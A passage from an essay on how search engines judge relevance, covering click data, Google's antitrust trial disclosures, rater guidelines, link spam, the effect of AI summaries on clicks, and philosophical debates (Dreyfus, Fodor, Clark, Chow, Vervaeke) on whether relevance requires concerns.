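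These inferred preferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first phase, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. Accuracy was no worse in the reversed condition, and it was 78.2% when the judges rated the full pages instead of the summaries. The rule works because it counts only decisions that go against the displayed order. A rule that ranks a clicked result above the next one down would be right 62.4% of the time even if everyone simply clicked the first link. In a follow-up, Joachims et al. (2007) found that such preferences are also accurate across a series of reworded queries, so an engine can learn from a searcher who gives up on one wording and succeeds with another.

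Engineers can also correct for position by dividing the clicks on each result by the share of searches in which people look at it. If people look at the first result in 90% of searches and at the fifth in only 30%, then 180 clicks on the first count as 180/0.9 = 200 and 90 clicks on the fifth count as 90/0.3 = 300, so the fifth is more attractive to people who notice it. To estimate the percentages, engineers can shuffle a few results for a small share of users and measure how the clicks change. Weighting clicks this way doesn't correct for the extra trust people place in the first result even when they have looked at both.

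No correction can recover clicks on a result that nobody saw. If the safety report starts on the ninth page, it gets no clicks, so the engine has no behavioural evidence for moving it up. People also click before they read, so a click reflects how good the summary looks. Reading time might help, but Joachims and colleagues cite conflicting studies. In some it predicted interest, while Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin found that it varied too much between people and tasks. Engines also seldom have data on what happens after the reading, such as whether the patient's fingers got warmer.

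### What the Google trial made public

Search companies rarely disclose how much they rely on clicks. An exception came from the antitrust suit the US government brought against Google in 2020, which went to trial in 2023. The list of exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* includes a 2017 internal presentation called "Life of a Click".

Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces the text of slides that the Google engineer Eric Lehman prepared for a company meeting at the end of 2016. One slide reads, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Lehman explained, "we watch how people react to documents and memorize their responses". In another exhibit, Google staff described the ten blue links as a way of asking "Which result is best?", to which "the answer is a click". They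 thought the page's plain design had made the results great because it was so good for learning from clicks.

Slides for colleagues tend to exaggerate, and these predate the use of large language models in search, but the court's findings are consistent with them. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly and found that "at every stage of the search process, user data is a critical input". Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a later passage describing the data: which result a person clicks, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they return from a page. Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of this data, an amount that would take Microsoft's Bing more than 17 years to collect.

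It is less clear how much the quantity of user data matters. In testimony before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), an expert witness agreed that he had no opinion on whether Microsoft's search would improve substantially if its user data doubled, because he had seen no experiment that could settle the question. Google's expert, Edward Fox, had run an experiment that used a version of Google to represent Microsoft's search, but it didn't test what would happen if the data only doubled.

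In the remedies decision, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors, which would make little sense if the data had no value. But the opinion also describes RankEmbed, a newer language-based ranking model that Google trains on search logs and scores from human raters. It gives better results than earlier ranking models with about a hundredth of the data. A model that has already learned much of the relevant information from text apparently needs fewer clicks.

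This is the best evidence so far for Dreyfus and Haugeland's reply that a search engine's competence derives from people with something at stake. When an engine memorises responses, its judgements are those of the people who responded. But memory can't explain all of its competence. Google has long reported that about 15% of the queries it receives each day are new, and a page published this morning has no history of clicks. In these cases the engine has to generalise from other queries and pages, though it still learned how to do so from human choices.

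### What Google asks its raters

Google also pays thousands of people to judge results. The practice goes back to its beginnings. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the full version of Brin and Page's paper, describes how trusted users rated results so that the two could see how a change to the ranking would affect earlier searches.

The company now publishes its instructions as the *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Raters give each result two grades. The "Needs Met" grade runs from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets" and measures how well the result serves someone who typed that query. The other grade measures the page's quality regardless of the query. To assign it, raters consider the page's purpose and whether its author has experience, expertise and authority, with trust as the most important consideration. Standards are higher for pages that could affect a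 reader's health or finances.

These instructions cover much of what clicks leave out. A searcher can't tell from a two-line summary whether a medical page is trustworthy, but a rater has time to check who wrote it. According to Google, a page's ratings don't directly change its position. But ratings can change the ranking indirectly, because engineers use them to choose between versions of the system and to train models such as RankEmbed.

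Like other paid assessors, though, a rater has to guess the need behind a query, so she would probably fail the safety report.

### People who aim at the signal

A link is good evidence of quality as long as its author made it for some reason other than to influence rankings. Once engines rank pages by links, people have a reason to create links that express no judgement. Kleinberg already worried about paid links and links that only help visitors move around a site. He discarded all links within a site, and suggested counting links from at most four to eight pages on any one site to the same page.

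PageRank has a particular weakness here. It gives every page a little rank, because the random surfer may jump anywhere, so somebody who can create pages cheaply can also create rank. Suppose a man who sells heated gloves sets up k pages that link only to his shop, and the shop links back to each of them and to nothing else. If nobody outside links to any of these pages, the rank of the shop settles at

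(1 + dk) / ((1 + d) × N).

With d = 0.85 and k = 100, this is about 46/N. The average page has a rank of 1/N, so the shop's rank is about 46 times the average, though nobody else has endorsed it.

Brin and Page thought that letting the surfer jump only to a chosen page or group of pages could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. The hundred glove pages would then have no rank to pass on unless a chain of links led to them from the chosen group. However, somebody has to decide which pages belong in the group, and review the decision when a trusted site starts selling links. Boldi and colleagues mention another defence, which is to check how a page's rank changes with d. This can help to detect link spam.

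Money can also distort the links without any fraud. *Inferring web communities from link topology* (Gibson et al., 1998) found that where both businesses and individuals publish on a topic, the leading authorities are overwhelmingly commercial pages, because businesses can afford to engineer links in their favour. The physician may find that the firms selling a treatment have more and better links to their pages than the people who tested it.

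Search engine optimisation, the trade of making pages rank higher, ranges from writing clear titles, which help everyone, to faking reviews and buying clicks. The harmful techniques raise a page's score without improving the page, as Clarke and Dietz's test system did when it exploited a model judge. The engine's operator responds by changing the formula, and the optimisers adapt. No signal is permanently safe from this, because people will start to imitate any signal that affects the ranking, so the operator has to keep checking the results against what searchers find useful.

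### Clicks and what people value on reflection

Even genuine clicks can mislead engineers who learn from behaviour, because they usually assume that people choose what they value. Jon Kleinberg later studied this problem with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has two ways of deciding, one impulsive and one that weighs long-term benefit. When an item appeals strongly to impulse, the user continues to the next one even if, on reflection, she would rather stop.

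The operator sees only how long a user stays. Long use can mean that the content is valuable to the user or that it is hard to stop using. In the model, changes that raise engagement can therefore leave the user worse off, and an operator that tests each change by its effect on engagement will keep these harmful changes.

They were thinking mainly of social media and video platforms, and a search usually has a natural end, but the problem can occur in search too. The patient with cold fingers might search for his symptoms at midnight and find that Raynaud's syndrome is occasionally the first sign of a serious disease. He clicks on headlines about the disease, reads for two hours, and wishes the next morning that he had gone to bed, but his clicks look the same as those of a man who found what he needed.

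More clicks can also mean a worse search. The physician who finds the right trial at once clicks once and leaves, but if the ranking is poor she may click ten times. Operators therefore look at other signs, such as whether people rephrase their query or come back another day. These come closer to considered preference, but they are still behaviour. To find out what people value on reflection, the operator has to ask some of them later, when they know how things turned out.

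### Whose goal engagement serves

A ranker that learns from clicks is a better candidate for having a goal than BM25 is. It changes the results, records how people respond and adjusts itself to get more clicks, as it was built to do. It may even show unfamiliar results to learn more. An observer could predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it wants clicks.

People choose the ranker's objective, as they do for other learned rankers. If engineers decide that return visits are a better measure than clicks, nothing in the ranker works to preserve the old measure.

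The operator's goals are much easier to identify, and they may conflict with the searcher's. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page predicted that engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from consumers' needs. A search for "cellular phone" on their own prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine paid by phone advertisers would have trouble justifying that result. They had also noticed that a major engine didn't return an airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that query.

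Google went on to make most of its money from advertising. In the *Dischler Testimony* (2023), a transcript from the antitrust trial, the Google executive Jerry Dischler agreed that the company's long-term success depends on both users and advertisers succeeding, and that dissatisfied users wouldn't come back. That gives the company a reason to serve the physician well, at least while she has somewhere else to go. When her interests and the advertisers' diverge, people at the company choose between them, and the ranker promotes results accordingly.

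### AI summaries and the supply of clicks

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries above many of its results. Users have less reason to click on the source pages when a summary answers their question. The Pew Research Center measured this in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), using March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults.

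| What users did | Searches with an AI summary | Searches without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source within the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

About 18% of the searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced clicks on ordinary results across all searches by roughly 8%. They may not have caused all of it, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, and people who type a long question may click less anyway. Google called the study's method flawed. In August 2025 it reported that the total clicks it sends to websites were roughly stable from year to year, but it didn't publish the figures.

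Later evidence mostly supports Pew on the direction of the effect, but the exact size is uncertain. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed partly to search engines that answer questions directly. In February 2026, the marketing-software company Ahrefs estimated that a summary reduces clicks on the first result by 58%, up from 34.5% in its April 2025 analysis. Ahrefs sells tools to people who want to improve their search ranking and, like Pew, it compared different queries instead of assigning summaries at random.

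When a searcher reads a summary and leaves without clicking, the ranking gets no judgement from her about which result is best. She may have learned what she needed or come to believe something false, and her behaviour is the same either way. With ordinary results, her choice of link would at least have distinguished one source from another.

The loss probably matters little for common queries, for which Google has far more clicks than it needs. But Pew's figures suggest that summaries are most frequent on long queries, which tend to be rare and have few clicks. "Can migraine pills make fingers cold in someone with low blood pressure" is such a query. Earlier searchers might have clicked on the safety report, and their clicks would have helped the physician. If they now read a summary instead, the engine gets much less evidence from them about which document should rank first.

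Google has other sources of evidence. Follow-up questions can reveal more than a click about what was missing from an answer. Raters and model judges can grade results that nobody has clicked. And if RankEmbed is typical, newer rankers need much less behavioural data than older ones did. These substitutes work best for subjects that people have already written about and judged at length. When a new migraine pill is released, the models' training texts contain nothing about its side effects, and the first useful evidence has to come from patients and physicians who notice them.

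The supply of links could shrink as well. Many people publish on the web because they want readers, or the income that readers bring. If people read summaries instead of the pages themselves, some writers will stop publishing and others will put their work behind a paywall. The pharmacist who keeps a reading list may take it down when nobody visits, and her link to the guideline will disappear too. There is little public evidence yet on whether this has made any ranking worse.

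## What philosophers have inferred from search engines

Search engines get much of their evidence about relevance from people who link to pages, click on results and rate them. Several writers had argued that no machine would ever search well before Google showed how much a machine could do with such evidence. Philosophers have since cited search engines for and against the view that finding what matters requires a mind, a body or a stake in the outcome.

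### Swanson's impossibility claims

In *Historical note* (1988), Don Swanson, the information scientist who made the discovery about Raynaud's syndrome, put forward nine "postulates of impotence" about what he thought retrieval could never achieve. Three of them are that nobody can fully express an information need in a request independent of its context, that a document's relevance depends on which other documents the reader takes into account, and that machines can't recognise meaning and so can't match human judgement in indexing. He concluded that fully automatic indexing and retrieval can't be consistently effective.

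His reason was that people judge relevance using their knowledge of who they are, what kind of world they live in and why they want what they are looking for. A machine would have to acquire this self-knowledge, be given it or manage without it, and he could hardly imagine any of these.

Some of his postulates apply to people too. A librarian searching for the physician also starts from a request that leaves out most of the context, and Janes's students and librarians often misjudged what other people needed. If these obstacles made good retrieval impossible, they would rule out human intermediaries as well as machines. Only the postulate about meaning distinguishes machines from people. "Consistently" also sets a high standard. In Blair and Maron's test, lawyers and trained searchers working together found about a fifth of the relevant documents.

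Swanson's reason is about what a searcher knows, not whether the searcher cares. The physician could write down at least part of why she wants what she is looking for, and a system with the patient's file could use that explanation. Swanson's reason implies that a searcher must have a stake in the outcome only if we also assume that nobody can know such things without caring about them.

### Dreyfus before and after Google

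In *On the Internet*, first published in 2001, Dreyfus argued that search programs could only count and compare symbols they didn't understand. A librarian files a book according to what it means and what readers want to know, but on the web anybody can link any page to any other for any reason. All links look alike to a program, so Dreyfus thought they would not help anyone search. To know which pages matter to human beings, he argued, a program would need common sense, which people have largely because they have bodies. He used "body" broadly, to include the moods that make things matter to us and our exposure to failure, injury and death, so a being without a body in this sense is more or less a being without concerns of its own.

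Dreyfus's main evidence was CYC, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1985 to give a computer the common sense that encyclopedia articles take for granted. After fifteen years and at least fifteen million dollars, Lenat's group demonstrated it on a collection of 20 photographs. When asked for someone relaxing, it found a picture of three men in beachwear holding surfboards, because programmers had already entered a description of the picture. It could tell that a man doing push-ups was not relaxing only if a programmer had labelled him as making an effort. People don't need the label, because they can imagine doing push-ups. They can also try whistling and chewing gum at the same time to find out whether it is possible, and can produce endless facts this way. Dreyfus quoted Swanson to sum up the problem and expected search to get worse as the web grew.

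CYC's failure shows that it is very hard to write down common sense fact by fact, but not that having a body is the only alternative. A current language model can usually answer the question about gum, because people have written a great deal about using their mouths.

Stoner (2004), in *In Defense of Hyperlinks*, replied to the first edition of Dreyfus's book. Stoner agreed that search engines would not understand documents in the foreseeable future, but denied that they had to. He pointed out that people don't link everything to everything else, though they could and Dreyfus had written as if they did. Somebody who understood both pages chose each link, so links are relevance judgements that a machine can read.

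He also argued that library classifications hide relevant books. Subject headings help a reader who wants to learn about breast cancer, but not one who wants novels in which a character has it. If librarians filed each book under every subject it touches, the headings would list too many books to help anyone choose. A library would probably file the physician's safety report under migraine drugs, where she has no reason to look. A link to it from a page about cold fingers would give her the one connection she needs.

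Stoner proposed an engine that finds groups of pages that link to one another and treats membership of a group as evidence of relevance. A page by someone who hates *Star Trek*, partly because its fan sites never update their news, might contain every word of the query "Star Trek news information". But if the page doesn't link to the fan sites, the engine could infer that it probably isn't useful. A page on the grammar of Klingon, a language invented for the series, might never mention *Star Trek*, but the engine could still find it because fans link to it. Kleinberg's hubs and authorities algorithm already worked in much the same way.

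Stoner was too optimistic that his engine would resist manipulation. He thought that no legitimate site would deliberately link to a spammer's page, and that this would give it an "insurmountable upper hand", but some owners of legitimate sites sell links. His main point held up well, though, and Dreyfus came to a similar view. In the second edition (2009), Dreyfus withdrew his prediction that search would fail, citing Google. He accepted that a program responding only to the form of symbols can use human judgement to calculate what is important to people, and that a larger web makes this easier. He still claimed that people who left their bodies behind for a life online would largely lose their sense of relevance.

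These two positions are compatible if the engine relies on the judgements of embodied people. Pages matter to those people because of their bodies, moods and projects, and the engine can then use their links to identify the pages that matter without needing a body itself.

But this change of mind meant that, after Google, Dreyfus could no longer use the failure of machines without bodies at search as part of his evidence for the embodiment thesis. And if a machine without a body can borrow other people's sense of relevance, a person without a body could presumably borrow it too, by using Google. The 2009 edition nevertheless lists our only reliable way of finding relevant information among the four things we would lose by living in cyberspace. Dreyfus described only the other three (the ability to acquire skills, a sense of reality and the possibility of a meaningful life) as part of what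 makes us human, so he may have thought this loss less serious. But on his view, the borrowing couldn't go on for ever if everyone gave up embodied life, because nobody would be left to make new judgements.

Dreyfus also described Google's method slightly wrongly. He wrote that it uses searchers' past clicks, but the papers he quoted, by Page, Brin and colleagues, describe links. A link usually comes from a writer who has read the page, whereas a searcher clicks before reading it. Google does use clicks, as the antitrust trial later confirmed. Clicks also suit Dreyfus's thesis better, because a searcher clicks out of a present concern, while an author may add a link merely out of courtesy.

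### Fodor's frame problem

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor was as pessimistic as the early Dreyfus, but his argument didn't depend on bodies or stakes. He was a leading defender of the theory that thinking is computation, the processing of symbols according to their form. He thought this theory explains perception well, because perception relies on specialised systems, or *modules*, that each use only a small store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because her visual system doesn't use what she knows. But anything she knows might matter when she decides what to believe.

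*Local Associations and Global Reason* (Clark, 2002) illustrates the problem with a man who seems to see a pink elephant hovering over the mantelpiece. He knows that he sees such elephants every New Year, and that they depend on how much champagne he has drunk, so he should conclude that it is time to stop drinking. To draw that conclusion from seeing an elephant, he has to use what he knows about champagne.

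Fodor named two features of this kind of reasoning. It is *isotropic*, meaning that any fact may be relevant to any other. When the physician wonders why her patient's fingers turned cold only last year, the explanation might be his migraine pill, a new job in a fish market or a broken boiler. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. One diagnosis that explains both the cold fingers and the faintness seems simpler than two, but only if it fits everything else she believes about the patient. To be reliable, she would apparently have to consult everything she knows, but she has time to consult only a little of it before the next appointment. For Fodor, the frame problem is how a mind can be both reliable and quick enough.

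Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, distinguish the problem of relevance from one about "global" properties such as simplicity. Fodor observed that the thought "no wind tomorrow" greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Because the thought has the same form in both cases, he inferred that its form can't determine how much it complicates a plan. Ludwig and Schneider reply that this argument defeats itself. It assumes that a fixed feature of a thought would have to complicate every plan equally. But Fodor defines the simplicity of a thought as whatever determines how much it complicates any given plan, and a fixed feature can do that, just as a key's fixed shape determines which doors it opens.

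Search engines also show that a property can depend on everything in a collection and still be computable. The weight that BM25 gives to "Raynaud" depends on the whole collection, and a page's PageRank depends on links all over the web. Programs compute both in many simple steps and store the results before anyone searches. It is less clear whether a mind could prepare for its own questions this way, since it would have to know in advance which properties to store.

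### Whether people meet Fodor's standard

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, argue that people consider some of the relevant evidence they have, but never all of it. In their example, someone invites his grandmother to dinner and decides on osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. He doesn't remember that she once said one can't find good veal any more. If people tried to consider all the relevant evidence, they would form far fewer beliefs, and some of these would still be false.

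They define information as more relevant to a person the more it changes her beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose someone with a lottery ticket could learn that she has won $500, or only that she has won either $10, $500 or $1,000. The first statement is more relevant because she learns more from it with no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent statement that includes a puzzle about square roots, because the puzzle takes more effort to process.

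A mind can't examine every piece of information to find the one with the best ratio of benefit to effort, but it can start with whatever is easiest to notice or recall and continue for as long as the effort is worthwhile. According to Sperber and Wilson, this works because evolution and learning have made the things that usually matter to us easy to notice and remember.

A search engine can partly copy this strategy by scoring the candidates that are easiest to score first and stopping when further work no longer improves the list. But in the theory, the benefit is a change in the physician's beliefs, which the engine can't observe directly, so it has to rely on clicks, ratings or what she types next.

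### Clark's answer from link structure

Clark divides Fodor's problem into *search*, finding the knowledge that bears on a question, and *evaluation*, deciding how much weight to give it. He suggests that brains might search roughly as Kleinberg's algorithm searches the web, by using the pattern of links around a few first results and ignoring most of the content. He was impressed by how little the word-matching engine, AltaVista, contributed. Only one of the leading authorities that Kleinberg reported for "java", "censorship", "search engines" and "Gates" had been among the text-based results, where it ranked 123rd.

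Another philosopher, Paul Churchland, had proposed that brains avoid the frame problem because they are neural networks. A glimpse of a smoky kitchen automatically activates what someone knows about burning toast, so she doesn't have to search through a list of facts. Clark replies that most of the brain never receives the signal from the smoky kitchen. Something has to route it to the part that stores knowledge about toast, so the frame problem reappears as a problem of routing.

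In Clark's proposal, simple pattern matching first activates a few areas of the brain, probably not the best ones. The connections around these areas then help to identify better ones, much as links from mediocre pages lead to good ones. Finally, groups of neurons that open and close channels between areas join the chosen areas into a temporary module for the task. Neuroscientists had already modelled such groups, but Clark acknowledged that nobody had shown how a brain could compute the necessary information about its own connections. Kleinberg's algorithm therefore shows that a method of this kind can take little computation, but it isn't evidence that brains use one.

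Clark thinks the same method helps with evaluation. Fodor assumed that a mind has to weigh evidence against either all its beliefs or an arbitrary selection of them. Link structure provides a selection that isn't arbitrary, and the mind can then judge simplicity within it. The physician might compare "he has developed a new disease" with "it is a side effect" using a dozen facts instead of many thousands. But if none of the dozen is about the pill, even a careful evaluation will lead her to the wrong diagnosis and make her more confident of it.

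Fodor's problem is also hardest in narrow cases, while Kleinberg's method suits broad topics. The man with the pink elephant needs one odd fact about himself, which may have few connections to anything else. Clark has a partial answer in another test, where Kleinberg's method started from Honda's home page and found those of Toyota, Ford and other car makers, although rival firms seldom link to one another. The method can therefore find a relation between two pages that neither page's author recorded, but only if other people have linked to both. It cannot find a connection that nobody has noticed.

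### Local decisions and concerned people

Clark also considers whether his explanation is circular. Kleinberg's algorithm works because people who already had a sense of relevance created the links. If the brain uses the same method, it might seem to need a little person inside it to create the connections. Clark answers that nobody designed the web's overall pattern of hubs and authorities. It emerged as thousands of people added links for their own local reasons. He thinks connections in the brain can likewise form through local processes, none of which has access to the whole.

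This is a good reply to the suggestion that somebody must have planned the whole pattern, but it is less helpful against the suggestion that somebody must have judged each link. The pharmacist who put the treatment guideline on her reading list had decided that people with cold fingers ought to read it. On the web, each of Clark's "local processes" is a person who can already solve the frame problem, whereas in the brain they are presumably cells, which can't judge relevance. Clark would still have to explain how the connections between cells come to reflect relevance. Learning is the obvious candidate, since areas that are often active together can become more strongly connected, but the web isn't an example of such learning.

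The reply is therefore weaker for search engines than for brains. Dreyfus and Haugeland can make their objection without assuming an overseer, as long as links are informative because a person with concerns made each one for a reason, and Clark describes the web in the same way.

Search engines learn what is relevant from human judgements, recorded in links and clicks. This is no objection to the claim that a device can pick out what serves someone's purpose without having concerns of its own. A physician also learns most of her medicine from other people, and she is no less competent for that. But because search engines depend on human judgements, they can't be used to settle whether the ability to tell what is relevant could exist in a world where nobody had ever cared about anything.

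Some evidence of relevance, however, doesn't consist of people's judgements. Suppose a program searches a million patient records and finds that people who take a certain migraine pill develop cold fingers four times as often as similar people who don't. The pattern is there because of what the pill does to the arteries, and the program can find it even if no physician has noticed it. People still chose to record prescriptions and symptoms, and the finding is relevant only if someone wants warm fingers. But the program relies on people much less than an engine that follows the pharmacist's link does, so it better illustrates what a tool without concerns can contribute.

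### Limiting what one examines and determining what is relevant

The philosopher Richard Samuels used search engines to defend the theory that the mind is a computer. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, by Chow (2013), discusses his papers of 2005 and 2010. Samuels argued that a mind with an enormous store of beliefs doesn't have to examine them all if it has good *heuristics*, which are shortcuts that often find much of what is relevant but offer no guarantee. He cited techniques like those of web search engines, which search billions of pages in a fraction of a second. He didn't consider it an objection that such techniques sometimes fail, since people often fail too.

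Fodor objected that a mind would need a further judgement of relevance to choose the right shortcut, then another to choose how to choose, and so on without end. Chow thinks this is a poor objection, because a few simple cues can trigger a shortcut, or the mind may simply use one that is built in. Search engines support his view, since an engine doesn't have to decide whether to consult its index.

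Chow's own objection to Samuels is that limiting what one examines isn't the same as determining what is relevant. He calls these the *computational* and the *epistemological* relevance problems. A person can solve the first without solving the second. For example, someone who answers every question by considering only the top three items on his grocery list limits his search efficiently, but this will seldom help him unless the question is about groceries. According to Chow, techniques like those of search engines retrieve information quickly but don't determine whether it is relevant. He thinks that when a program does return relevant information, its programmers had decided beforehand what would be relevant to what.

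The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" almost instantly, but the person who typed the words has already worked out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the task. The mystery is how a mind could work this out.

These objections hold for an index, since a list of the pages that contain "Raynaud" doesn't determine which of them would help the physician. They apply less well to the ranking that follows. People chose a learned ranker's objective and supplied its examples, but the ranker estimates how useful each page is likely to be even for new queries and new pages that no programmer or rater has considered.

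The banana example remains a good objection when the query leaves out the decisive fact, as the physician's query leaves out the migraine pill. But if a language model receives the patient's whole file and picks out the migraine pill to search for on its own, it has done what the user does in the encyclopedia's example. Chow wrote before systems could do this, so his objection to search engines doesn't settle what to think of such language models. They may have learned from human texts that pills can cause cold fingers, but no one told them to look into this patient's pill.

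Chow doesn't think that people solve the epistemological problem either. One thing has what he calls *objective relevance* to another if it would make a difference to it, whether or not anyone knows this. The motion of falling objects on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets long before Newton discovered the connection. Discovering such connections takes a great deal of research, and in everyday life people don't try. They manage by solving a third problem, the *representational* one, of keeping their knowledge organised so that simple shortcuts usually lead to something useful. Chow compares this with looking for a Sherlock Holmes story in a bookcase that holds hundreds of books. The search is quick if the owner has arranged them by author or genre, but if they are in random order, no method of searching will do as well except by luck.

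On this account, minds and search engines have more in common than Chow's objection to Samuels suggests. An engine's shortcuts, like a mind's, work only because its collection has a useful structure. But the structure comes from different sources. Chow suggests that a mind's knowledge comes to reflect how things are related because its senses track the world, while people did most of the organising on the web.

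Objective relevance is also a very high standard, much like Hjørland's. On the first day of her search, the physician couldn't identify what was objectively relevant any better than her search engine could. If both fail to meet this standard, it can't explain what she has that the engine lacks.

### Relevance realisation

A more recent school of thought treats relevance as something that living things bring about. In 2012 John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argued that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself, because the things that are relevant on different occasions have nothing in common. They compared relevance to fitness in biology. No list of traits makes an organism fit in every environment, but biologists can explain how natural selection produces fit organisms. Likewise, cognitive scientists could explain *relevance realisation*, the process by which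 an organism comes to treat some things as relevant and ignore the rest. Vervaeke and his co-authors described this process as continually balancing opposed tendencies, such as exploiting what already works and exploring alternatives.

That account doesn't obviously exclude machines. A search engine also balances exploitation against exploration if it usually shows results with a good record but sometimes shows an unfamiliar one to measure how people respond. But an engineer sets that balance, or sets the objective by which the engine adjusts it.

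In 2024 Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and three colleagues made a much stronger claim, that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realisation. They argued that algorithms work in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem, whereas organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined. An organism therefore has to make a problem well-defined before it can apply any rules to it. They traced this ability to the way living things are organised. Every organism, from a bacterium to a person, has to keep producing and maintaining its own body, so its surroundings matter to it.

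This describes the physician's search quite well. She started with a vague unease about a patient, turned it into a question and gave the engine three words. The engine worked in the small world she had made for it. Someone who holds the theory can therefore accept that search engines are very good at what they do and still deny that they realise relevance.

A machine may help to define a problem that matters to somebody else, even if nothing matters to a search engine in the way that things matter to a bacterium. For example, the question "Does he take any regular medicines?" can turn a physician's unease into a better-defined problem, whether a person or a machine asks it. Jaeger and his colleagues would answer that the machine can ask it only because people have already framed many similar problems.

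Their impossibility claim is also about capturing the process *completely*. Samuels's remark about guarantees applies here, although he made it about a different argument. A method that can't do everything an organism can may still pick out what a person needs most of the time, and Sperber and Wilson's dinner host does no better than that. In 2022, Vervaeke himself, with Brett Andersen and Mark Miller, connected relevance realisation with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts how much weight to give its errors. Researchers often express that theory in models that a computer can run. Such models may leave out something essential about living things, but they make it harder to claim that we can learn little from algorithms about how relevance realisation works.

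### Where each author stands on the argument

The table refers by number to the steps of the argument from search engines: (1) relevance is a relation to someone's need, (2) a device can track that relation without having the need, (3) search engines do this successfully, and (4) competence is possible without concerns of one's own. None of these authors discusses the argument in this form, so the positions below are inferences from what they wrote.

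| Author | Accepts | Denies or doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swanson | Step 1 | Step 2, because a machine would lack the necessary self-knowledge, and so steps 3 and 4 |
| Dreyfus, 2001 | Step 1 | Steps 2 to 4, because a machine has no body |
| Dreyfus, 2009 | Steps 1 to 3, where the engine uses embodied people's judgements | Step 4, if it means that the competence could exist without such people |
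| Stoner | Steps 1 to 3, and step 4 for borrowed judgements | Nothing directly |
| Fodor | Takes no position on needs or concerns | Step 2 for open-ended reasoning, if the device works only by computation |
| Clark | Steps 2 and 3 for broad topics | Nothing directly, but he doesn't show that useful links could arise on the web without concerned people |
| Samuels | Steps 2 and 3, in the sense that shortcuts often find what is relevant | Nothing directly |
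| Chow | Step 3, if it means only that engines limit what they examine | Step 3, if it means that engines determine what is relevant |
| Sperber and Wilson | Step 1, with an effect on a person's beliefs in place of a need | Take no position on search engines |
| Vervaeke and colleagues, 2012 | Step 1, broadly | Leave step 2 open |
| Jaeger and colleagues, 2024 | Steps 2 and 3, where people have already defined the problem | Steps 2 and 4 for ill-defined problems |

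## Problems in which nobody can yet say what is relevant

Jaeger and his colleagues argued that algorithms work in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem. Most searches take place in such a world. When the physician looks for a trial of a drug, four conditions usually hold:

1. Somebody has a need and can state at least part of it.
2. That person recognises a useful item on seeing it.
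3. The item exists, and the system has indexed it.
4. Serious misses come to light.

Search engines depend heavily on these conditions. The first gives the engine a query, the second gives it clicks and relevance judgements to learn from, and the third gives it something to find. The fourth lets engineers hear about the worst failures and correct them.

A problem is *open-ended* if nobody has fixed the need, the standard of success or the range of possible answers beforehand. Open-ended problems aren't always harder than others. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number is extremely hard, but the problem isn't open-ended, since all three are fixed and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Choosing what to study next year is open-ended even for someone who decides in five minutes.

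### Searching before one knows what to look for

White, Kules and colleagues (2006), in *Supporting Exploratory Search*, ask how someone could search for classical music he might enjoy if he doesn't know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. His situation resembles Belkin's anomalous state of knowledge, but most of the people Belkin recorded had a research problem that a good document might help to solve. The listener will only develop a taste in this music by listening to it. Until he does, the set of relevant items used to calculate precision and recall has no settled members.

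There is plausibly already a fact about which recordings he would enjoy on his first evening, and a music service could predict it from what people with similar habits enjoy. But his later taste may depend on what he hears first. If he starts with string quartets, he may come to want different things than if he starts with opera, so the service's recommendations would help create the need they are supposed to serve.

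*Exploratory search* is the usual name for this mixture of querying and browsing. Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, contrasts it with *lookup*, in which someone wants a fact or a known document. Lookup suits an exchange in which the person asks and the system answers. Someone searching to learn about a subject has to compare and interpret many results, and keeps rewording the query to find out what the main concepts cover. An investigator may search for months, and may be looking for a gap, such as an experiment that nobody has done. Finding nothing is then the useful result, if the search was thorough. Marchionini notes that investigators therefore care more about recall than precision, while web search engines aim for precision on the first page.

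He recommends interfaces that let people look around before they ask for anything. His Relation Browser lists the categories of a collection, such as subject and language. When the user moves the mouse over "educational", the display immediately shows how many educational items are in each language. In a video library he helped build, about half of the searches began with keywords and half with a category. The home page offered both, so this shows that many people will browse when they can, but it doesn't show that they had no keywords in mind. Somebody also has to choose the categories, and a browser that sorts music by century won't show a listener that he likes slow pieces.

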